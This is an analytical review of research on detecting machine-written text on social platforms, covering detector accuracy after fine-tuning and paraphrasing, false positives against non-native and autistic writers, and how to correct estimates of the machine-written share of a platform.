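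Average word length was a weak clue even before fine-tuning. Its largest effect size was 0.18, which corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.59. This is another reason to be cautious about its first place in the feature ranking that Pagan and colleagues published for X.

Fine-tuning can also push a measure past the human value. Unmodified GPT-4o tended to use more hashtags than people (0.26), and the fine-tuned version used fewer (−0.29). Many of the human tweets came from sources that collected them by searching for particular hashtags, so people's hashtag use is probably unusually high here. Even so, a rule that flags tweets with many hashtags would work on the unmodified model but flag mostly people after fine-tuning.

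### How much harder detection became

These are accuracies for tweets written from a topic summary, where guessing would give about 50%. The fine-tuned models are the ones trained on 2,000 tweets.

| Detector | Generating model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Llama 3.2 1B | 90.5% | 70.8% |
| Log-likelihood | Llama 3 8B | 92.8% | 65.3% |
| Binoculars | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 49.1% |
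| Trained neural classifier | GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | GPT-4o | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human judges | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first four rows describe conditions that a moderator would rarely have. Log-likelihood used the model that generated the tweets to score them, the Binoculars threshold was fitted to the same kind of tweets, and the classifier was trained on labelled tweets from the same model it was tested on.

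At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier caught every tweet from unmodified GPT-4o but only 13% of those from the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B cut the share of its tweets that log-likelihood caught from 52% to 9%. Binoculars caught only 0.2% of tweets even from unmodified GPT-4o, less than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

The human judges were 250 people recruited online. The researchers discarded the answers of 94 who missed planted giveaways such as a tweet beginning "As an AI assistant". Participants expected machine tweets to be formal, grammatical and full of emoji and hashtags. These cues helped them recognize tweets from the unmodified model but misled them about tweets from the fine-tuned one.

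The researchers removed links and @mentions from every tweet, reasoning that anyone running a campaign could add suitable ones separately. The classifier's accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o was 71.6% without links and mentions and 79.2% with them, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from removing them.

### Why a related measurement model did not help

Someone who fine-tunes a model for a campaign is unlikely to publish it. Dawkins and colleagues therefore tried two substitutes as the measurement model. One was the original, unmodified model. The other was a "sister" that they had fine-tuned in the same way on a different number of tweets from the same collection. Here are the AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT:

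| Generating model | Measured with itself | With the original | With the sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 800 tweets | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2,000 tweets | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, 800 tweets | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 tweets | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The sister model beat the original model in only one of the four cases. With plain log-likelihood it was slightly better in all four, but its AUROC was only 0.63 to 0.69. For tweets from GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC close to 0.5 with every measurement model tested.

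A likely explanation is that unmodified chatbots share strong patterns that other language models can also predict well. Fine-tuning on human tweets removes most of these patterns, leaving small errors in imitation that are specific to each model and depend on the details of its training. The sister model has learned the general patterns of tweets, so it predicts human tweets and the other model's tweets about equally well.

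The results from trained classifiers fit this explanation. A classifier trained on tweets from unmodified Llama 3 8B was 97.8% accurate on tweets from unmodified GPT-4o, a much larger model from another company, but one trained on unmodified GPT-4o was only 50.5% accurate on fine-tuned GPT-4o. Tweets from the two unmodified models were therefore more alike than tweets from GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning.

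### Prompted and fine-tuned replies in two languages

The reply dataset by Münker and colleagues shows which kinds of features fine-tuning changes. For each language, the researchers averaged the features of 1,000 human replies and of Qwen3 8B's prompted and fine-tuned replies to the same posts. They then measured how similar the resulting profiles were, with 1 meaning the same profile. These are the similarities to human replies, first for the prompted model and then for the fine-tuned one:

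| Features | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Style and complexity, including TTR and readability | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| Grammar and named entities | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.98 |
| Topic, emotion and sentiment | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| Clusters of similar meaning | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.96 |

Fine-tuning helped most with the clusters of meaning. In German, it barely helped with the group of measures that includes TTR and readability. That group also includes scores for bias and moral language, so the result doesn't show how TTR itself changed. The comparison also uses only averages, so it doesn't capture differences in spread.

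On the same group of features, the German prompted and fine-tuned replies had a similarity of only 0.70, lower than the similarity of either to the human replies. Fine-tuning therefore did more than move the replies part of the way toward human writing. It probably overshot on some features, as it did with GPT-4o's hashtags.

### What the prompt asks for

A model that rewrites a person's text keeps some of that person's wording, which weakens the signal even without fine-tuning. In the tweet experiment, the trained classifier was 99.9% accurate when GPT-4o wrote from a topic summary, 90.0% when it paraphrased a human tweet and 86.7% when it wrote variations on one. The accuracy of log-likelihood dropped more. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 92.8% to 65.3% with a single paraphrase, as large a drop as fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets caused. Paraphrasing GPT-4o's output twice more raised the classifier's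 accuracy to 94.0%, presumably because each pass replaced more of the person's wording with the model's.

A measure can shift in the opposite direction when a model edits text instead of generating it. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and scientific abstracts with texts from eight open models. The generated texts averaged about two standard deviations above the human mean in TTR and about one above it in word entropy. Length alone is unlikely to have caused both increases, since it usually moves the two measures in opposite directions.

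When three of the models edited human texts instead, TTR rose only slightly and word entropy fell. A rule that treats high word entropy as a sign of machine writing would therefore tend to miss edited text. A classifier using 14 countable features had an AUROC of 0.97 for generated text and 0.80 for edited text.

The TTR result is the opposite of the one for tweets, where machine text had the lower ratio. The two studies used different models, tasks and text lengths, so it isn't clear which of these differences caused the reversal.

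Perplexity also depends on the combination of task and model. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compares LLaMA, which writes one token after another, with LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in a whole passage over several rounds. When the models rephrased human text, LLaDA's output had an average perplexity of 44.6, close to the human originals' 43.0, while LLaMA's averaged 18.4. When they generated abstracts, LLaDA's output had the lower perplexity, at 17.3 compared with 25.3 for LLaMA's.

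### Sampling temperature

A lower temperature favors likely tokens, so it tends to reduce both perplexity and lexical diversity. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had Llama 3.2 3B write from the same prompts at different settings. These are the averages:

| Text | Perplexity | Lexical diversity (MTLD) |
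|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.3 | 95 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 28 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 39 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 70 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 38.1 | 121 |

At 0.9, the machine text was more predictable and less diverse than the human text, and at 1.0 both differences reversed. Average lengths were similar throughout, so length doesn't explain this pattern. The exact perplexities are uncertain because a few garbled texts can raise an average a lot.

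The AUROC of Binoculars was 0.99 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.94 at 0.9. At 1.1 it fell to 0.02, which means Binoculars almost always ranked human text as more likely to be machine-written than machine text. This reversal has limited practical importance because temperatures above 1 often produced nonsense.

Temperature had a much smaller effect in Shan and colleagues' study. When they raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 79.5%. This is probably partly because their model was instruction-tuned, whereas Dubois and colleagues seem to have used a base model. Tuning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer tokens, so changing the temperature has less effect. The classifier also used features such as punctuation and sentence length, which may depend less on how the model samples.

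*AI Brown and AI Koditex* measured moving-average TTR in English and Czech at temperatures of 0 and 1. Diversity was at least as high at 1 as at 0 in every case except DeepSeek's Czech text. Several Anthropic models were close to the human level at both temperatures, so the choice of model can matter more than the temperature.

Changing the sampling settings does little to make one model sound like many people. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, generated comments on YouTube videos with 35 models from nine providers. Varying a single model's settings made its comments only marginally more diverse, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Combining several models increased diversity more, though human comments remained the most diverse. This supports looking for repetition across a set of posts, at least where one model wrote many of them.

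### A default style that changes with each release

Word count, TTR, word entropy and perplexity mostly pick up the default style of particular models, which can change whenever a company releases a new model. Tripto and colleagues found that models from the same provider resembled each other more than models from different providers, but models from one provider can still differ sharply. Shan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their eight open models, and accuracy ranged from 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B to 99.1%. The classifier for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B scored 98.8%.

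The useful features also differed between models. Shuffling TTR and retraining the classifier reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B but did not reduce it for GPT-OSS 120B. Testing only the smaller model would therefore have given a misleading picture of how useful TTR was for the larger one.

Detection accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini, two newer commercial models. Something about the smaller tests may account for these low scores, because accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 97.8% in the main test but 80.7% in the smaller temperature test at the same setting. The scores therefore don't establish that commercial models write more like people.

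Detectors that use more features can also become less accurate as new models appear. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) trained a separate detector for each of seven models, with GPT-2 perplexity among the features. Each detector worked well on essays from the model it was trained on, but the paper warns that detectors built for earlier models often perform poorly on text from newer ones.

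*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) studied scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions. Detectors trained and tested on the same version caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites at a 1% false positive rate. Detectors trained only on each company's earliest version caught far fewer of the later versions' rewrites. The decline wasn't steady, so a detector's age is a poor guide to how well it still works, and its operator would have to retest it on text from each new release.

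Longer prose can also be checked without retraining a detector. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models, when asked who wrote a text, rival trained detectors in accuracy and false positive rate across 36,427 documents. Machine-written text can therefore remain detectable after a simple statistic has stopped working, but asking a leading model about every post gives up the low cost that made such statistics attractive.

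## People wrongly flagged as machines

A detector wrongly flags people whose writing has the property it treats as a sign of a machine, so the people affected depend on the measure. Low perplexity is common in simple, conventional or famous text, and long words are common in formal prose.

### Essays by non-native English writers

The best-known study of this problem is *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023). It tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by eighth-graders in the United States. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the others.

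In Optics & Photonics News, James Zou, one of the researchers, attributes the errors to vocabulary. Language models assign high probabilities to common words, so text that uses mostly common words has low perplexity.

The researchers tested this by asking ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The detectors then flagged significantly fewer of the essays, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, which reprints the study. Simplifying the words in the American essays lowered their perplexity and led to more false flags. However, ChatGPT may have changed more than the vocabulary, so word choice may not be the only cause.

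Pangram, which sells a detector, objects that the sample was small and that the researchers counted essays edited by a chatbot as human. The second objection doesn't affect the 61.3%, which comes from unedited essays. Pangram accepts that the seven detectors were strongly biased. A more serious problem is that the two groups differed in age and task as well as language, which could explain part of the gap.

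Turnitin, another detection company, responded with its own test. It found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. Most posts on social platforms are much shorter than that, so the result offers little reassurance there.

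Other studies have produced similar figures. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review from April 2026, covers six experiments in which detectors flagged a median of 55.7% of non-native students' writing and 3.2% of native speakers'. Newer detectors may do better.

### Retests in English and Czech

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the original English essays. Plagramme flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones.

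The TOEFL essays were again more predictable when perplexity was measured with Llama 3.2 1B. Their log-perplexity averaged 2.50, compared with 2.99 for the American essays (perplexities of about 12 and 20). If both groups follow a bell curve, a random TOEFL essay has lower perplexity than a random American one about 80% of the time. But Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else must have caused its errors.

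The difference in perplexity was reversed in Czech, where log-perplexity averaged 3.48 for 450 essays by non-native writers and 3.19 for 450 by native schoolchildren. Al Ali and colleagues explain that a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, while spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so. Czech has many word endings to get wrong, so the mistakes had the larger effect. Learners who write simply and make few mistakes are probably the most likely to be flagged for low perplexity.

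*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors on human texts and machine rewrites of them, grouped by characteristics such as the writer's race, disability, age and dialect. One detector, ZipPy, uses a perplexity proxy based on how easily a text compresses. It is unclear whether the paper's precision and recall refer to human or machine text, so they can't be converted into false positive rates. ZipPy's results on short messages in three varieties of English are poor either way. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.98 mean it gave nearly all the texts the same label.

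### Formulaic genres

Some genres are predictable no matter who writes in them. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) treats academic prose by second-language writers as one such genre because of its recurring features.

A perplexity threshold can fail badly on a formulaic genre, as the Czech data show. Average log-perplexity was 3.30 for human text from a general collection of news, magazines and books, and 2.14 for GPT-4o's imitations of it. A threshold halfway between, at 2.72, would flag only about 2% of the human texts, assuming a bell curve. But it would flag about 85% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which averaged 2.34.

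Detectors that don't use perplexity can also wrongly flag people. Al Ali and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies in the general collection, and it flagged 80.2% of the thesis abstracts. Their neural classifier flagged 66.2%, while Plagramme flagged only 4%. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) finds that a benchmark pooled across countries and fields can make ordinary differences in academic style look like machine writing.

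### Careful editing

If mistakes raise perplexity, correcting them should make a text look more like a machine's. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested this with 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing. Each document serves as its own comparison, so differences in author and topic can't explain the results. These are the shares flagged among the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022:

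| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 75.8% | 70.1% |

The paper's tables disagree about some of these rates, and the ones here come from its full results.

The 99.6% mostly reflects the choice of threshold. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a score from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, this flags any text with a perplexity below about 148. The 200-token human passages that Janga and Zhan measured had a GPT-2 perplexity of about 32, so almost any text of that length would be flagged. The rate for Binoculars is also hard to interpret, because the printed formula gives higher scores to higher ratios, while Binoculars normally treats a low ratio as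 a sign of machine text.

Careful editing can make a writer look more or less like a machine, depending on the detector. Editing made the documents slightly more predictable, which raised their scores on log-likelihood and Fast-DetectGPT, but it lowered their scores on MAGE and RADAR.

Editing hardly affected the countable measures. In a sample of 6,000 documents, average word length rose from 5.20 to 5.25 letters and the type-token ratio from 0.407 to 0.412.

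### Memorized texts

A language model can memorize text that appears often in its training data. If it gives every token in a famous passage a probability of 0.8, the passage has a perplexity of 1.25, far below that of ordinary machine text. This is probably why Binoculars misclassified the US Constitution as machine-written.

Less famous writing may have the same problem. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that any text in a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. NPR suggests this predictability as a possible reason.

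Word count, average word length, type-token ratio and word entropy don't use a language model, so memorization doesn't affect them. These measures avoid that risk for someone who posts song lyrics, though repetitive lyrics may still have an unusually low type-token ratio.

### Likely-autistic writers on Reddit

Some autistic people report being wrongly accused of using AI. Chambers and Kelley looked for evidence in 59,947 Reddit posts, one per user. They compared posts from 13 forums for autistic people with those from 12 general forums that also have long, first-person posts. They call the groups "likely-autistic" and "general-Reddit" because they couldn't verify who was autistic. Their detector was a neural classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2.

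The detector flagged 1.9% of posts likely written by autistic people and 1.5% of general posts. The general posts were longer, and the detector flagged long posts less often, so a second test used 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates in that test were 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of five posts per thousand. After controlling for perplexity, burstiness, word length, sentence length and date, the odds of being flagged were 50% higher for posts likely written by autistic people.

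Low perplexity can't explain this gap. The two groups had similar perplexity and burstiness (variation in sentence length), and both measures were slightly higher in the likely-autistic posts, which should have made those posts look more human. In the 300-word test, neither measure had a significant effect on the detector's score.

Topic is another plausible explanation, because the likely-autistic posts come from forums about autism and the classifier may have learned to associate some of their vocabulary with GPT-2. Autistic writers may instead use more set phrases, which average perplexity might not reveal. Comparing posts by both groups in the same forum would help separate the writer's effect from the topic's.

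The groups also overlap, since some people in the general forums are autistic and some in the autism forums are not, so Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true difference is larger. That may be right, but it assumes that autism rather than topic causes the gap. They tested only one detector, which is now seven years old.

### Academic abstracts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two current commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. These later flags aren't confirmed errors, because nobody knows which authors used AI.

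Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology ones. Neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology, which suggests that the difference isn't due to a bias against the humanities. Perhaps more authors in those fields now use chatbots, or they have started to write more like chatbots.

Karr and colleagues also found that abstracts scored higher if they had more words of at least ten letters or more words from a standard list of academic vocabulary, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. Adjusting for text length reduced the correlations only a little. However, they calculated them on the original abstracts combined with versions that Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten. Models tend to use longer words than people, so the correlations could appear even if the detectors never misjudged a human text. They are therefore weak evidence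 that long words cause false positives.

Fancier vocabulary helped the TOEFL writers avoid being flagged by the detectors of 2023, but it is not a reliable defense, because a detector that treats long words as a sign of machine writing might be more likely to flag them.

When Gemini rewrote an author's abstract to "sound better and more human-like", Pangram flagged 64% of the results for the older papers and 80% for the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags could count as errors where an institution allows AI help with wording, though the prompt asked for more than corrected grammar. But when the researchers ran the machine-written versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors, each detector missed at least 96% of them. An author who openly uses AI to polish a text may therefore be flagged more often than one who tries to hide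 it.

Asking a small chatbot for a verdict worked badly. GPT-5 Nano flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

### When machine-written posts are rare

Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and a measure catches 80% of them while flagging 10% of human posts. It flags 160 of the 200 machine posts and 980 of the 9,800 human ones. Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged posts, or 14%, are machine-written. In general, if *s* is the share of posts that are machine-written:

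share of flags that are right = *s* × TPR / (*s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. This is how the result changes with the false positive rate if the measure still catches 80% of machine posts:

| False positive rate | Human posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 14% |
| 5% | 490 | 25% |
| 1% | 98 | 62% |
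| 0.5% | 49 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 94% |

Most of the flagged posts are machine-written only if the false positive rate is below about 1.6%. BERT was about 75% accurate on the replies that were hardest to detect in Pagan and colleagues' study. If it misclassified human and machine replies equally often, only 6% of the posts it flagged here would be machine-written.

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose non-native writers produce a tenth of the human posts, and a measure flags 55% of their posts and 5% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is 10%, but non-native writers receive 55% of the false flags.

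People wrongly flagged once are likely to be flagged again, because their style carries over from post to post. A moderator who treats several flags on one account as independent evidence would overestimate the chance that the account is run by a machine.

### Trained detectors and a cap on false positives

Defenders of detection can reply that the worst results come from simple or outdated measures. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) with an open-source RoBERTa classifier on 1,992 passages of news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The machine-written passages came from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

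Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both close to zero on medium and long passages and slightly higher on short ones. Its performance remained largely stable on passages under 50 words. OriginalityAI and GPTZero did fairly well on longer text but were unsuitable for passages that short. Jabarian and Imas judged the RoBERTa classifier unsuitable for high-stakes use.

"Artificial Writing and Automated Detection" proposes capping the false positive rate, for example at 0.5%, and comparing how much machine text each detector catches within that cap. Of the detectors tested, only Pangram met the 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to detect machine text. Perplexity proxies, word count and lexical diversity would probably fail this test on single posts, because they could meet the cap only by missing most machine text.

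If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.5% therefore requires about 600 human texts with no errors, and ideally that many for each genre and group of writers. Pangram flagged none of 306 older abstracts, which is consistent with a rate of up to 1%.

Training alone doesn't make a detector reliable. In Park and colleagues' test, RADAR flagged about three-quarters of the unedited human documents, and an older RoBERTa classifier flagged 93%. How well a detector resists humanizers also seems to depend on the humanizer. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught text altered by StealthGPT, but Karr and colleagues found that it missed nearly everything altered by Undetectable AI.

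### Disputes over flagged writing

NPR reported in October 2026 on Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote herself. The client hired someone else but told NPR that the reasons were experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping her writing will look more human.

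Agreement among several detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share the same flaws. Chambers and Kelley checked the results of OpenAI's classifier with a free online detector and got identical scores, so the online detector was probably running the same model.

NPR also describes a June 2026 test of four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram, the most consistently accurate, recognized AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine text, and in 37 of 40 that a person had rewritten from machine text. These figures measure how often Pangram catches machine text, so they don't settle complaints about false positives like McGraw's.

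Individual disputes don't show how often a detector is wrong, because even a very accurate detector can wrongly flag many writers. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a detector that checks a million human texts wrongly flags 5,000 of them.

Trained detectors don't necessarily make the same errors on simple vocabulary and memorized text as detectors that rely on perplexity. GPTZero says it abandoned perplexity in 2023, and Plagramme's scores barely correlate with it. But Plagramme still flagged nearly a quarter of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. To show that its detector is fair, a company has to publish false positive rates for different groups of writers, not just say that it doesn't use perplexity.

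The Authors Guild, which represents writers, warns that an author who is wrongly flagged can lose a contract and a reputation. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, says that editors who suspect a submission is machine-written should reject it without accusing the writer. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories before deciding. That may help a student or a novelist, but someone accused over a 15-word reply rarely has a draft to show.

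## Estimating how much of a platform is machine-written

Estimating what share of a platform is machine-written doesn't require classifying every post correctly, but counting flagged posts gives the wrong answer. In the previous section's example, 2% of posts were machine-written. The measure caught 80% of them but also flagged 10% of human posts, so it flagged 11.4% of all posts, almost six times the true machine-written share.

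### Correcting the flagged share

The flagged posts are a mix of machine posts that the detector caught and human posts that it got wrong. If *s* is the true share of machine posts, and TPR and FPR are again the true and false positive rates:

flagged share = *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR

Solving for *s* gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

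In the example, this is (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02, or 2%, which is right. But the researcher has to know the error rates. Here is the estimate for different assumptions about the false positive rate:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated machine-written share |
|---|---|
| 8% | 4.7% |
| 9% | 3.4% |
| 10% (correct) | 2.0% |
| 11% | 0.6% |
| 12% | −0.9% |

For small errors, each percentage point of error in the false positive rate changes the estimate by about (1 − *s*)/(TPR − FPR) points, which is 1.4 here. The same error in the true positive rate changes it by about *s*/(TPR − FPR), or 0.03 points. The false positive rate therefore matters most where machine text is rare, but the true positive rate becomes important as machine text becomes common.

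A sample of a million posts reduces random error in the estimate to less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it doesn't reduce the error caused by using a wrong false positive rate. Measuring a 10% false positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 human-written posts, ideally from the same platform.

A researcher can also estimate the share from the average of a simple measure, without flagging any posts:

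true share = (observed average − human average) / (machine average − human average)

In the first section's example, words average 4.2 letters in human text and 4.5 in machine text, so a platform average of 4.23 leads to an estimate that 10% of the text is machine-written. But if the average for human text has risen to 4.23, the true share is zero.

### Posts from before ChatGPT

People wrote nearly all posts from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so a detector's flags on those posts are mostly false positives. The share of those posts it flags is roughly the share it would flag on a platform with no machine-written text.

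The best example is *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained a neural classifier on text from 12 language models and on human text, including posts from 2018 to 2021, then ran it on 2.4 million later texts of at least 150 characters.

| Platform | Texts | Flagged in January 2022 | Later flagged share | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
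| Medium | 1,170,821 articles | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 1.82% |
| Quora | 245,131 answers | 2.06% | 38.95% (August 2023) | 1.36% |
| Reddit | 982,440 comments | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% |

The paper's abstract presents these as changes up to October 2024, but Quora's flagged share peaked at 38.95% and had fallen to about 20% by autumn 2024. The Reddit data also end earlier, in July 2024.

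If the classifier catches 98% of machine text, the correction lowers Medium's figure only slightly, from 37.0% to 36.6%. Reddit's falls from 2.45% to 0.8%, or to 1.2% if the false positive rate is 1.3%, the share the classifier flagged on Reddit in 2022 before ChatGPT. More than half of the Reddit flags are therefore probably errors.

The 98% figure is probably optimistic, because Sun and colleagues measured it on a random sample of the same collection that supplied the training data. When they trained the detector without social media posts, its accuracy was only 63.1% on Reddit text and 68.4% on Quora text. If the detector caught only 60% of the machine-written text on these platforms, the true share would be about 60% on Medium and about 2% on Reddit.

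The timing suggests that the rise is real. The flagged share reached 10.2% on Medium and 15.1% on Quora in December 2022, ChatGPT's first full month. Human writing habits are unlikely to change that fast.

Simple measures would have been nearly useless for estimating how much of Reddit is machine-written. On the same benchmark, GPT-2 log-likelihood was 73% accurate. If it were equally accurate on human and machine text, it would flag about 27% of comments on a platform where only 1% were machine-written. A one-point error in the false positive rate would then move the estimated share of machine text by more than two points.

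The floor also depends on the kind of text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English-language webpages. From 2021 to mid-2022, it flagged about 1.1% of .com pages and 0.5% of .edu pages. In 2026, it flagged 9.35% and 1.03%. Subtracting the .com floor from the 2026 .edu rate would suggest that .edu sites have no machine text, while subtracting the .edu floor leaves about half a percent.

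Individual forums can also have unusual false positive rates. In the Reddit study by La Cava and colleagues, the highest monthly share in any forum was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. But their detector had already flagged comments there before ChatGPT was released. They inspected some of these, found missing punctuation and repetitive patterns, and attributed the comments to older text generators. Teenagers posting repetitive jokes could produce the same patterns, so part of the 8.46% may be false positives specific to that forum.

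Using a floor from 2021 assumes that the false positive rate hasn't changed since then. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, a detector may flag more of their own writing than it did before, which would make the corrected estimate too high.

### Which posts count

A prevalence figure applies only to the posts the researchers kept. La Cava and colleagues kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, and the peak of "up to 9%" in their abstract refers to one forum in one month. The other high peaks were 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience, both in July 2023, while r/politics never exceeded 1.28%. The 51 forums and 36 months give up to 1,836 monthly figures, and the highest of them will be high partly by chance.

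They report that lowering their threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles the estimate. The increase could come from machine comments that the stricter threshold missed, or from more human comments flagged by mistake. Without a false positive rate for Reddit at each threshold, we can't tell which, or whether the strict estimate is too low.

About 2% of active users wrote all the flagged comments. These users may have relied heavily on chatbots, or they may write in a style that the detector tends to misjudge.

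The largest recent count comes from the detection company Pangram. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the company analyzed 1,002,627 posts that users of its browser extension saw on LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit, and published the results in July 2026. It flagged 13.8% of the posts. About a third of all the posts and 62% of the flagged ones came from LinkedIn, so a sample with a smaller share of LinkedIn posts would have had a much lower overall figure.

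Pangram excluded posts under 50 words, which removes most posts on some platforms. The r/politics comments studied in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) have a median length of 21 words, and three-quarters have 41 words or fewer. Pangram's figures therefore can't show what share of all posts is machine-written.

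The estimate also depends on the age of the material. Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026, but 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages had a date in their code, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

### Circular confirmation

Researchers rarely know who wrote the posts they study, so some use simple measures to support a detector's classifications. These measures help only if they add information that the detector didn't already use.

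To study how ChatGPT changed political discussion, Wang and colleagues collected 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and after its release, and from the same months a year earlier. They scored comments with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector and labelled those below the 30th percentile of its "human probability" as LLM-assisted. These comments were longer and had more passive verbs and lower GPT-2 perplexity, which the paper describes as common features of machine text.

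A 30th-percentile cut-off labels 30% of comments as machine-written, no matter who wrote them. Three of the four three-month periods came before ChatGPT's release, so most of the labelled comments are probably human. Even after the release, if 1% of comments were machine-written and all of them fell below the cut-off, only about one label in 30 would be right. Wang and colleagues call the label probabilistic. They report similar findings with cut-offs at the 10th and 50th percentiles and present this as a sign of robustness, but a label that covers half of all comments can't isolate machine-written ones if they are rare.

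The detector is also poorly suited to these comments. Nearly three-quarters of them have a human probability below 0.5, though most predate ChatGPT. OpenAI's detector was 61.5% accurate on Sun and colleagues' benchmark, worse than plain log-likelihood. One of Wang and colleagues' example comments, whose author openly credits ChatGPT, has a human probability of 0.13. Since the 25th percentile is 0.009 and the median is 0.165, the cut-off is probably below 0.13, which would put this comment in the "human-generated" group.

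The three supporting features are mostly not independent of the score or of each other:

- **Perplexity:** OpenAI trained the detector to recognize GPT-2's output, which is text that GPT-2 finds predictable. GPT-2 perplexity measures much the same property.
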